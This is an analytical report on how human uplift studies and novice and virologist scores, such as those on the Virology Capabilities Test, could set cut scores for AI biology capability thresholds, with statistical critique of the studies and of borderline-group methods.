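The judges in these surveys worked for the company whose obligations depended on their answer, a conflict of interest that no licensing office would allow. As a useful check, METR estimated in late 2026 that the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic was about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi thinks this contradicts Anthropic's decision not to count Mythos 5.2 as having crossed its threshold for accelerating research. But the estimate is for a newer internal model, and METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. So even the strongest outside evidence can be about a slightly different model from the one being classified.

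## Which groups of people have uplift studies tested, and how did they score?

Few dangerous AI models exist, but researchers can recruit as many people as they can pay for. Three experiments from 2025, one at a computer and two in a laboratory, compared unaided and assisted novices on biology tasks. A separate project measured how well specialist virologists do on one of the computer tests.

Most of the scores come from the computer experiment, in which Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices questions from eight tests (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Most of the team worked at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cited (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues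 ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025).

### Who counted as a novice

Zhang and colleagues defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on self-reported backgrounds. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film, communications and psychology, answered the written questions over two months. The other 47, who had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Only the written tests had an expert group, so the comparison with experts depends on ten people rather than 57.

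Some of the ten were not complete beginners. One was studying computer science and another was doing a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. In notes on a question answered without AI, one participant mentioned "past wet lab work" (hands-on work in a biology laboratory). Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have got more out of them than a typical novice would.

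Hong and colleagues were stricter, accepting only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the trial's main techniques. On a 30-point scale of laboratory experience, participants averaged just under 5. But many knew some biology, since 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. The 127 who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the population average of 100. Romero-Severson and colleagues chose employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

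These differences matter because a capability threshold usually describes a kind of person. Anthropic's weapons threshold describes people with a basic technical background, and Hong's participants are close to that. English and film graduates probably know less science, so using their scores for the unaided group would make that group look weaker than the people Anthropic describes.

### What help they had

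Unaided novices in all three experiments could search the web but not use AI. Hong's team blocked AI tools on the network and stopped participants from posting on forums or sending messages, although a real attacker could do both. Zhang's team could not rule out that someone had used a model elsewhere, but most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

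The ten people who took Zhang's written tests alternated between answering one question with AI and the next without it, so the same people make up the unaided and assisted groups. The other 47 worked in only one condition, as did everyone in the two laboratory experiments, where the researchers assigned people at random.

Assisted novices in Zhang's experiment could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11% of participants used it. Hong's participants had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The Los Alamos group had OpenAI's older o1. Developers have released much stronger models since, so none of these scores measures what an assisted novice could do in late 2026.

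In Hong's trial, some participants with model access hardly used the models, while others generated up to 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words). About 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to interpret. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

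### Who the experts were

The only well-described expert group comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025. Each question describes a problem with an experiment, and the examinee must say what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, of which 322 passed review. The virologists recruited had at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six years.

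SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas they named as their expertise, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. They would probably have scored lower on random questions from the whole test.

The score is still surprisingly low for specialists answering questions in their own specialities. SecureBio notes that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus. The scoring is also harsh, because the examinee has to pick out all the true statements, and no others, from a list of 4 to 10. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that someone is not an expert.

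Zhang and colleagues give an expert score of 22.2% on the same test, so they probably used the same virologists' results. The experts, who were not a third arm of the experiment, had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues, whereas novices had up to an hour and a half. If more time would have helped the experts, the comparison favours the novices.

The test seems to have changed over time, so anyone using these figures also has to check which version they came from. SecureBio counted 101 questions without images out of 322. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, lists 107 out of 279 and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions without images.

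### Scores on the computer tests

The table gives the average scores that Zhang and colleagues report for five of the tasks. A dash marks a score that they do not give in their text.

| Test | Unaided novices | Assisted novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
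| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no expert group |
| One of three biology coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | no expert group |

Four of the eight tests had an expert score, and assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The exception was the molecular biology test, which covers basic laboratory techniques. The ranking of the two groups therefore depends on the test, even within one field, and assisted novices don't always score between unaided novices and experts.

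Across all the tests, AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy.

Unaided novices scored so low on the virology test partly because SecureBio removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, the only help unaided novices had. Their score may be no better than guessing. Someone who marks four statements true or false at random gets them all right one time in 16, or 6.3%, although with ten statements the chance falls to one in 1,024. A group scoring near zero can't go much lower, so its scores are a poor measure of how far these novices are below the experts.

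On the long-form virology task, which took up to 13 hours, novices with AI did no better than novices without it. Zhang's team had given every participant the published paper the task was based on, so nobody had to find it. They think this turned the task into interpreting a paper and left less for AI to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions and had to score the last part on seven criteria instead of ten. These problems make the result poor evidence that AI does not help with long tasks.

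Models working alone usually beat assisted novices. On the molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who had AI. The reverse happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But only one person answered each of the 18 questions, and a few participants had found some of the test's questions online, so this exception may not be reliable. An assisted novice's score therefore depends on both how good the model is and how well the person used it.

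### Scores in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues gave participants 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no technical teaching, to complete five tasks. The main outcome, chosen before the trial began, was completing all three tasks in the core sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The table gives the share of each group that succeeded, including people who dropped out. Hong's team published some of these shares, and the others follow from the differences and ratios they reported.

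| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary task | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Core task A | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Core task B | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Core task C | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Final task | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people completed the core sequence without AI and four with it, which is too few to rule out a real benefit. The team calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Afterwards, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). So a modest benefit is likely, no benefit is possible, and a fivefold benefit like the one on Zhang's virology test is very unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

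Experts had expected much higher completion rates. The team planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would finish the core sequence. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast 12% and 27%. Like the experts in Benton's study, they misjudged how hard the tasks would be.

The trial had no expert group, so nobody knows how many trained biologists would have finished the same tasks under the same rules. But the researchers did use their own trained staff's performance to set the final pass mark for one core task. They had given participants too little of one material to make the original mark realistic. After the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, they cut the mark to a fifth of its original value to match what their staff could achieve.

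In the much smaller Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave five people access to the internet and another five access to the internet and o1. Everyone had two attempts at a three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed it, compared with one of the five without. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time.

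After the second attempt, four of the five participants with AI had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five without AI also succeeded, but it describes only two successes, one on each attempt. Specialists stepped in when people got stuck, so even the group without AI had some help. Romero-Severson's team concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups well, and that studies this small should describe how people succeed or fail rather than test for statistical significance.

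Assisted novices outscored virologists on Zhang's computer tests. In Hong's laboratory trial, which used models of about the same generation, assisted novices were no more likely than unaided novices to finish the work. In the driving example, Zhang's tests are like the simulator and Hong's trial is closer to the road. Nobody took both, so we can't tell whether the people with the best computer scores would also have done best in the laboratory. A tester would need to know this before using a computer test to decide who is dangerous.

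### Whose individual scores are public

Most ways of calculating a cut score need more than each group's average. The table lists what each study offers.

| Study | Unaided novices | Assisted novices | Experts | What it shows about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, written tests | 10 people | the same 10 | on four tests | Charts only |
| SecureBio | none | none | number not stated | The average, and the ranks of three AI models among the experts |
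| Hong and colleagues | 76 | 77 | none | How many people reached each step of a task |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 5 | 5 | none | Enough to work out each person's first attempt |

The AI models' ranks among the experts give a rough estimate of how widely the experts' scores varied. SecureBio reports that o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% (81st percentile), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% (75th percentile). If the experts' scores followed a normal curve with an average of 22.1%, o3's rank would imply a standard deviation of about 14 points, Gemini's about 18 and Claude's about 17. These estimates are rough because the models' scores come from the whole test, while their ranks come from comparisons on each virologist's own questions, and because a normal curve this wide puts several per cent of experts below zero.

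Zhang and colleagues plot the novices' individual answers on charts but do not publish a table of scores or standard deviations. Even with the data, the spread would be hard to interpret because each person answered so few questions. Two people answered each of the 60 virology questions, so if the ten participants shared the work equally, each answered about six questions with AI and six without, or twice as many if Zhang's team counted two people per condition. If someone could answer 27.7% of all such questions, their score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 18 points on six questions and 13 points on 12. For an AI model that answers all 322 questions, the standard deviation from the choice of questions is only about 2.5 points, so the spread of these novices' scores would greatly overstate the spread to expect among models.

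Using the same ten people in both groups also makes the cut score less precise. This design is good for measuring uplift, because subtracting each person's two scores cancels out differences between people. But a cut score halfway between the groups depends on the sum of the two averages, so those differences add up. With a standard deviation of 16 points, the cut score would have a standard error of 3.6 points for two separate groups of ten, and 4.4 points if the same ten people were in both groups and their two scores had a correlation of 0.5.

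Hong's trial scored each task as a pass or a fail, so the pass rates come with no separate measure of spread. But Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. Adding up the steps would give every participant a score from 0 to 22, which is much more useful for setting a cut than a pass rate of 5%. The published counts give the spread on each task but not each person's total, because they don't link a person's results across tasks. The team has published its analysis code, but the paper does not refer to a file of individual results.

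The separate milestones that the team also set for each task would make a worse scale. On core task C, 14 people with AI succeeded, but only ten reached the milestone meant to mark partial progress. The milestone and the final result measured different things, so a person could pass the task without reaching the milestone.

The Los Alamos pilot, the smallest study, is the only one whose text lets a reader work out every participant's result. With one point for each day completed on the first attempt, the five people without AI scored 0, 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the five with it scored 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3. The averages are 1.2 and 2.2, and the standard deviation is 1.1 in both groups. These results are enough to calculate a cut score between unaided and assisted novices, but it would be very uncertain with only ten people and scores from 0 to 3. Zhang's team has the data for a better cut score and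 could publish the data in a single table of each person's answers, without the questions.

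## What cut score would novices and experts give, and does it apply to a model?

Group averages are enough to set a first cut score. Unaided novices are the lower group and experts the higher one. If the groups have equal spreads and equal shares of the population, and both kinds of misclassification are equally serious, the cut score is the midpoint between the two averages. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues report averages of 5.1% for unaided novices and 22.2% for virologists, so the cut score is 13.7%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the averages are 10.4% and 31.0%, so the cut score is 20.7%.

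### How firm are these cut scores?

Equal spread is a doubtful assumption, because people who know nothing about a subject usually score closer together than people who know something. Zhang's team does not give the novices' standard deviation, but the virologists' can be estimated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 36 virologists took the test and that their 78th-percentile score was 30.8%. On a normal curve, the 78th percentile is 0.77 standard deviations above the mean, which was 22.1%, so the standard deviation is (30.8 − 22.1)/0.77, or 11.3 points. The AI models' ranks among the virologists suggested 14 to 18 points, but this estimate is better because it uses only the virologists' own scores.

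If the virologists' standard deviation is 11.3 points, the cut score depends little on how much the novices vary. The two groups' curves cross at the cut score, which is 14.0% if the novices' standard deviation is 9 points, 13.3% if it is 6 and 10.8% if it is 3. With a novice standard deviation of 6 points, ten novices and 36 virologists, the cut score has a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% range of about 11% to 16%. Relative to the gap between the groups, that is about as precise as the colonoscopy cut score.

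The test separates its groups less well than the colonoscopy tool does, though. If the novices' scores vary as much as the virologists', a cut score of 13.7% would pass 22% of novices and fail 22% of virologists, and a medical school would hesitate to use a pass mark that failed so many specialists.

The pathogen test's cut is harder to check. Zhang and colleagues use 31% as the experts' average, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 31% as above the median expert's score. Neither gives the spread of the experts' scores.

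### Models passed the cut long ago

The table lists some models' scores beside the human figures. Beam is an open-weight model from the company Reflection, which tested it only on the virology questions without images.

| Examinee | Virology test | Human pathogen test |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided novices | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| **Cut score** | **13.7%** | **20.7%** |
| Experts | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | – |
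| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 55.8% | – |
| Beam (2026) | 52%, text only | 61% |

According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. The human cut score is well below what the median virologist probably scored, so Gemini 1.5 Pro was almost certainly above it, and earlier models may have been too. Models had therefore been above the cut for more than a year when SecureBio published the test.

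Weaker models also pass. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its model scored at or below other open-source models on both tests, but about the same as the experts. On the pathogen test, the lowest score among the 13 open models in Reflection's comparison was 48.3%, more than twice the cut score.

Plausible changes to how harmful each error is, or how common each group is, would not raise the cut into the range where models score. Under the equal-spread formula with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, raising the virology cut to o3's 43.8% would require Ap/Bq to be about 57. A false positive would have to be 57 times as harmful as a false negative, or novice-like models 57 times as common as expert-like ones. Raising the cut to Astra's score would require a ratio of about 280. Most developers would treat a false negative as the more harmful error, which lowers the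 cut.

If 13.7% marked a capability threshold, every leading model since early 2024 would have needed stronger safeguards. Those models could all be dangerous, but the evidence suggests that the cut measures something other than danger. Hong's laboratory trial did not find a large benefit, as it should have if any model scoring above the cut could do a virologist's job for a novice. The trial's models were of the same generation as o3, which scored more than three times the cut. SecureBio also says that its test does not measure hazardousness as such, since researchers use all the techniques in it every day for beneficial work.

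The cut might still help to rule models out. A model that scores below 13.7% is closer to a layperson with a search engine than to a virologist, so it would probably be little help to that layperson. A developer with a small model could use the cut to decide against more expensive tests. Leading models in 2026 are already known to score above the cut, so it can't rule them out.

### When the groups score the same

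The midpoint formula gives a cut score even when the group expected to score higher scores lower. On Zhang's long-form virology task, novices averaged 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The midpoint is 55.8%, but a person who scores above it is, if anything, more likely to have worked without AI.

The cut also becomes unstable as the averages converge, because the correction for group shares and the relative severity of errors grows. If the standard deviation is 20 points and the averages are two points apart, treating a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative raises the cut by 139 points, which is off the scale. If the averages are equal, the two curves coincide and no score is a better cut than any other.

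Hong's trial, which allows only a contrast between unaided and assisted novices, comes close to this, and a licensing office would learn almost nothing from such a test. Of the participants who completed all three core tasks, 44% were in the AI group, compared with 51% of those who did not. Even on the core task with the largest gap between the groups, only 56% of those who succeeded were in the AI group, compared with 41% of those who failed.

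The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues yields a poor cut score. The midpoint between the groups' first-attempt averages is 1.7 days, and using it as the cut puts one of the five people without AI and two of the five with it in the wrong group.

A laboratory cut score could still separate novices from trained biologists, but finding it would require putting biologists through the same eight weeks as Hong's novices.

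### The model alone or the person using it

So far the examinee has been the model. A developer could instead compare the cut with the scores of novices who use the model, which might change the verdict. The table shows both approaches, using Zhang's figures except for o3's score.

| Test | Cut score | Experts | Novices with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 13.7% | 22.2% | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3) |
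| Human pathogens | 20.7% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of several models) |
| Molecular biology | not known | 32.5% | 25.3% | 49.2% |

AI alone and novices with AI both pass the first two tests. On the molecular biology test, a developer who used the experts' average as the cut score would pass AI alone but not novices with AI. Under the midpoint rule, assisted novices would pass that test only if unaided novices had averaged less than 18.1%, and Zhang's text does not give their average.

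Reflection's own trial had a starker result. The company recruited 20 people without a scientific education and asked each to write a plan to recreate a dangerous historical virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. They had five hours and no other help. A specialist graded the plans against 14 criteria, and nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. Yet both models, working alone, score above 50% on the text-only virology questions.

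The two tests differ, so the difference in examinees can't explain the whole gap. Reflection tested no unaided novices and no virologists, and even a trained person's five-hour plan might have scored zero. One participant with Kimi K3 scored 56 and earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection treated this person as an outlier and concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But for a misuse threshold, the person who succeeds matters more than the median participant. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the trial can't show how rare such people are.

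Novices usually score below the models they use, apparently because they don't know which answers to trust. In Zhang's experiment, 80.5% of assisted novices asked a model for the answer directly, but 83.1% tried to check what it told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when the answers differed. If the novices' 60 questions were typical of the whole virology test, someone who copied o3's answers would have scored about 44%, compared with the novices' 27.7%. Users who learn which model to trust should get closer to 44%. A model's own score is therefore a fair forecast of what a practised user could achieve on written questions, and it takes much less work to obtain.

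The forecast is much less reliable for laboratory work, because a chatbot cannot handle a pipette. Romero-Severson's volunteers also found that the model invented details about their equipment, which confused them badly. A model's score on written questions does not account for the time a novice loses to such mistakes.

The wording of the threshold should decide who the examinee is. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is about meaningfully helping novices create known severe threats, so the natural examinee is a novice using the model. Testing the model alone usually gives a higher score, which makes false alarms more likely.

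Switching to people who answer only a few questions also makes the cut easier to exceed by chance. On six virology questions, one correct answer is enough to exceed 13.7%. An unaided novice with a 5.1% chance of getting each question right would do that 27% of the time, but would almost never exceed 13.7% on all 322 questions. A developer would need a separate cut for people who answer only a handful.

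### Are novices and virologists the right groups?

The main advantage of human reference groups is that people can be classified without a test score. A virologist with six years in the laboratory can be told from a film graduate by training alone, whereas developers sort AI models mostly by tests. The human classification still isn't fully independent of the test, because SecureBio dropped questions that non-experts could answer. People much like the lower group therefore influenced which questions remained, and this lowers the cut.

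Nobody judged the recruits incompetent, but a few people in the wrong group would change the cut little. If one novice in ten was as good as a virologist, the rest averaged 3.2% and the cut should be 12.7%. If a fifth of the virologists were no better than novices, the rest averaged 26.5% and the cut should be 15.8%. Both corrections are small compared with the 30 points between the cut and o3's score.

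A more serious problem is that the sorting must reflect the ability that matters, and a virologist can be competent without being dangerous. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky only through someone's intentions and actions. Similarly, *Principles and Guidelines*, a 2025 framework by Paskov and colleagues at the research institute RAND, uses "uplift" for any measurable gain in human performance, whether or not it creates a risk.

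Capability thresholds leave intentions out on purpose. A developer assumes that some users are malicious and asks what those users could do. A malicious virologist would be dangerous, so virologists have the relevant ability even if none of them would misuse it.

Some thresholds are also worded as comparisons with people. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help to novices, and its Critical threshold covers help that would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's CB-2 label is for a model that could replace rare experts. If a threshold is defined by what a model adds to a novice or whether it can replace an expert, novice and expert scores are part of what the threshold means.

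This defence supports using people, but not the particular contrast behind the 13.7%. OpenAI's High threshold compares what novices can do with and without a model, and neither group consists of virologists. Anthropic's wording does refer to experts, but they are people who could develop a new weapon, while SecureBio accepted virologists with a single year of graduate-level research. Outscoring those virologists doesn't show that a model could replace the much rarer experts Anthropic describes.

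OpenAI says openly that the link between troubleshooting and danger is a hypothesis. It supposes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory work, especially the practical knowledge that people rarely write down. If that is right, a model that solves laboratory problems as well as a virologist removes the obstacle, and virologists' scores are a sensible standard. In Hong's trial, the most direct evidence on this, the obstacle mostly remained.

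SecureBio anticipated one possible reason, which is that a novice may not know enough to describe a failed experiment in as much detail as the test's questions do. It replies that manuals and AI models can help a novice reach the point of asking such a detailed question. This is plausible, but the test starts with that question already written.

### Do equal scores mean equal ability?

The reference groups must also resemble the examinees the cut will apply to. Virologists and language models have very different strengths, and a total score can hide this. For example, a test might have 50 questions on published facts and 50 on photographs of failed experiments. People learn both skills in the same laboratories, so someone who gets 30 of the first kind right will probably get about 30 of the second. A model that has read the whole literature might also score 60, but by getting all 50 facts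 and only ten photographs right. It would be far less useful than the person for working out why an experiment failed.

Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it across two populations if examinees of equal ability have the same expected score on every question, whichever population they belong to. Without it, a cut score from one population means something different in the other.

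Suppose, for example, that a person's expected total is 10 + 0.5 × ability, so a cut of 40 corresponds to an ability of 60. Suppose also that models gain points with ability at the same rate but start 15 points higher, because wide reading earns them marks unrelated to that ability. Their expected total is then 25 + 0.5 × ability, so the equivalent cut for models is 55. A model that scores 45 would pass the human cut with an ability of only 40. If models gained points at a different rate, the size of the correction would depend on the ability at the cut.

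A developer could discover that the difference is 15 points only with several models whose ability was known from evidence outside the test. The developer turned to people because it lacked such models.

OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that the difference is real. The table compares Astra with a scientist at the 80th percentile on three tests of laboratory troubleshooting. ProtocolQA uses published protocols in which its developers planted errors, and TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that experts wrote from their own work and that are not available online.

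| Test | Experts who took it | 80th-percentile expert | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 36 | about 31% | 55.8% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 19 | 54% | 41.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% |

A person who scored far above most specialists on two of these tests would probably not score below them on the third. Astra scored below them on the third, which was built from published protocols, and that is odd if models owe their lead to reading. The comparison is loose because different scientists took each test and the formats differ, but it doesn't support the idea that one scale of ability fits both people and models.

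In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. The biologists who questioned it in conversation still thought it needed human input because of its limits in judgment and perspective. Few people with such scores would need that kind of supervision.

SecureBio attributes the models' high scores to training text that contains the pooled opinion of the whole field and answer keys that reward agreement with other virologists. A virologist's score depends largely on which experiments that person has done, while a model's depends on how well it has learned from what everyone else wrote. SecureBio has also found a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the key, so at the top of the scale it is not always clear whether the model or the key is right.

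Someone who cares only about the quality of advice can reject this objection. A correct answer helps a novice equally whether it comes from experience or reading. If the questions are a fair sample of the problems a novice would face, then a score of 55% means the model solves 55% of them, and its underlying ability doesn't matter. I find no better defence of the human cut for thresholds about help to novices.

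The cut score applies to a model only if the test samples topics fairly. The virology test leaves out general laboratory methods and the most hazardous material. Wrong advice at a single step can also stop a real project, so a model's weak topics may matter more than its average score.

Developers could partly check whether a human cut score applies to models by comparing which questions people and models get right, which doesn't require a dangerous model. If the same questions were hard for both, using the same cut score would be easier to defend. But the virologists answered only questions in their own specialities, so each question has few human answers.

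### Tools, time, pay and specialism

People and models also took the tests under different conditions, as the table shows for the virology questions.

| | Virologists | Unaided novices | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 15 to 30 minutes | up to 90 minutes | no clock, but usually a limit on output |
| Help allowed | anything except AI and colleagues | web search | none in Reflection's tests |
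| Questions | their own specialities | a share of 60 questions | the whole test or all its text-only questions |
| Attempts | one | one | an average over several runs |

Some of these differences favoured the virologists, who could search the web and got questions in fields they had chosen. Others may have lowered people's scores. The novices who took Zhang's written tests earned $28 an hour whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to try hard. Virologists with a whole afternoon for each question might have scored well above 22%.

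Astra would have scored above the cut however well the virologists had done. If they had answered every question correctly, the midpoint between them and the novices would have been 52.6%, still below Astra's 55.8%. For o3 to fall below the cut, the virologists would have had to average more than 82.5%.

Refusals have no real counterpart among human examinees. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio notes that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both beat GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but those may have been the easier ones. OpenAI also reports a figure that counts refusals as correct, which raises Astra's virology score from 55.8% to 63.1%. Small human samples also distort comparisons. On SecureBio's hardest biology test, GPT-5.5 outscored every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions.

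The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues would reveal many of these differences. Under this standard, developers should state how many people took the test, describe any differences between the human and AI versions, and justify comparing a model's average with a different statistic for people. Developers without human results should explain why they have none and defend the reference point they use instead.

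For trials, *Principles and Guidelines* similarly recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. A cut score should be described just as specifically. The 13.7% is the virology score that best separates ten people with a search engine, few of whom had any scientific training, from 36 virologists who answered questions in their own specialities. A score defined by those two groups is an unlikely place to draw a line for AI models.

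Test conditions matter most when people and models score close together. On ProtocolQA, Astra scores about 13 points below the 80th-percentile scientist, and only 19 scientists took the test. A different group of scientists or a longer time limit could change whether a model scores above or below the cut score.

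## Could a borderline group be found?

The virology cut of 13.7% comes from novices and specialists. The borderline-group method would instead set the cut at the median score of a group in the middle. For a capability threshold, the ideal group would be AI models that are only just dangerous, but nobody has identified any. If people stand in for models, their skill has to lie between a novice's and an expert's.

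### Who is in the middle?

The *Cut Scores Primer*, which Zieky and Perie wrote for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), defines the borderline as the point where the best people in the lower class and the worst in the higher one become indistinguishable. In virology, a borderline examinee would be someone a judge could as easily call a strong novice as a weak expert. Someone of average ability may not fit that description.

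Doctoral students are the obvious candidates for a borderline group. They know some of the literature, have done some laboratory work, and have supervisors who can say which of them are nearly ready to work alone. But they range from beginners to people about to graduate, and many would already qualify for SecureBio's expert group, which accepted virologists with one year of graduate-level research.

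Laboratory technicians carry out procedures every day, but many rarely have to work out why an experiment failed. They would probably do better at the bench than on a written test, so their test scores could understate their ability. Partly trained amateurs, such as people who took a few courses or taught themselves, vary the most, and usually nobody has watched them work. A job title or course certificate is only a rough guide to ability, for the same reason Shepard gave about teaching and mastery.

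A borderline group of doctoral students would be cheap to test. If 30 of them took the Virology Capabilities Test and their scores varied as much as the virologists' did, their median would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. The median would presumably fall between the novices' 5.1% and the virologists' 22.1%. Leading models passed that range long ago, so the new cut would be better justified than 13.7% but would classify those models the same way.

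Uplift studies don't supply borderline examinees either, because most of them recruit novices or experts. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues recruited only novices. OpenAI ran a study in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The students might count as a middle group, depending on how much they had studied.

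Amazon's own trial deliberately excluded people of intermediate skill. For the chemical and biological parts, participants needed at least one college-level course in the subject, and anyone who had completed a degree in it was excluded as too skilled. Gupta and colleagues argue that skilled people could plan an attack without a model, so including them would inflate the measured effect. This is doubtful, because random assignment puts equally skilled people in both groups. Their better argument is that most safety frameworks are concerned with whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, and testing experts doesn't show that. A study designed to measure uplift therefore has good reason to leave out the people needed to set a cut score.

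Amazon's safety framework does name an in-between class in one threshold, its cyber threshold, which it describes in terms of help for a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. An uplift study for that threshold would have to recruit such people. But they would be the people receiving help, so their unaided scores would show their skill before they get help, not how much help is dangerous.

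### When "borderline" means "not sure"

Even when borderline examinees are available, judges may choose the wrong people. They often call someone borderline because they don't know enough to decide, as Mills suspected of the teachers in Louisiana. Shulruf, Damodaran and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing the defensibility of examiners' marks in high stake OSCEs*, report that medical examiners commonly give borderline grades when they lack the information for a clear pass or fail. At their medical school in Sydney, the grade was called "borderline pass", and course leaders complained that examiners gave it to students whose performance they had described in written comments as not good enough to pass.

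The school changed the label to "borderline" and defined it as being unable to decide. It then turned each borderline grade into a pass or a fail with a formula. Suppose p, b and f are the numbers of passes, borderlines and fails. The formula calculates

index = p/(p + b) × b/(b + f)

once for all the grades a student received at a station and once for all the grades that students received on the criterion in question. If the student's index is at least as high as the criterion's, the borderline grade becomes a pass. A student with three passes, one borderline and one fail has an index of 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.375. On an easy criterion with an index of 0.86, that student's borderline grade becomes a fail.

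The formula treats a borderline grade as missing information and fills it in from the other grades. In an earlier test, it got 77% of decisions right. The borderline-group method treats the same grade as a measurement of ability and takes the group's median score. If the judges couldn't place half of a borderline group, the median describes a mixture of strong and weak people and could fall almost anywhere.

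Experienced examiners also disagree about what counts as a borderline performance. McGown, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories used in borderline regression valid?*, asked examiners at two British medical schools to place typical candidates on a line from 0 (a typical fail) to 1 (a typical excellent). Across the 117 usable answers, the borderline candidate's average position was 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.09 for a good candidate. Shulruf, Adelstein and colleagues (2018), in *Borderline grades in high stakes clinical examinations*, attribute much of the variation between examiners to indecision near the cut score.

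AI developers are like the undecided examiner. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards. Calling it a borderline model and using its score as the cut would treat uncertainty about its danger as evidence that it was just dangerous enough to need them.

### Grading the work instead of the person

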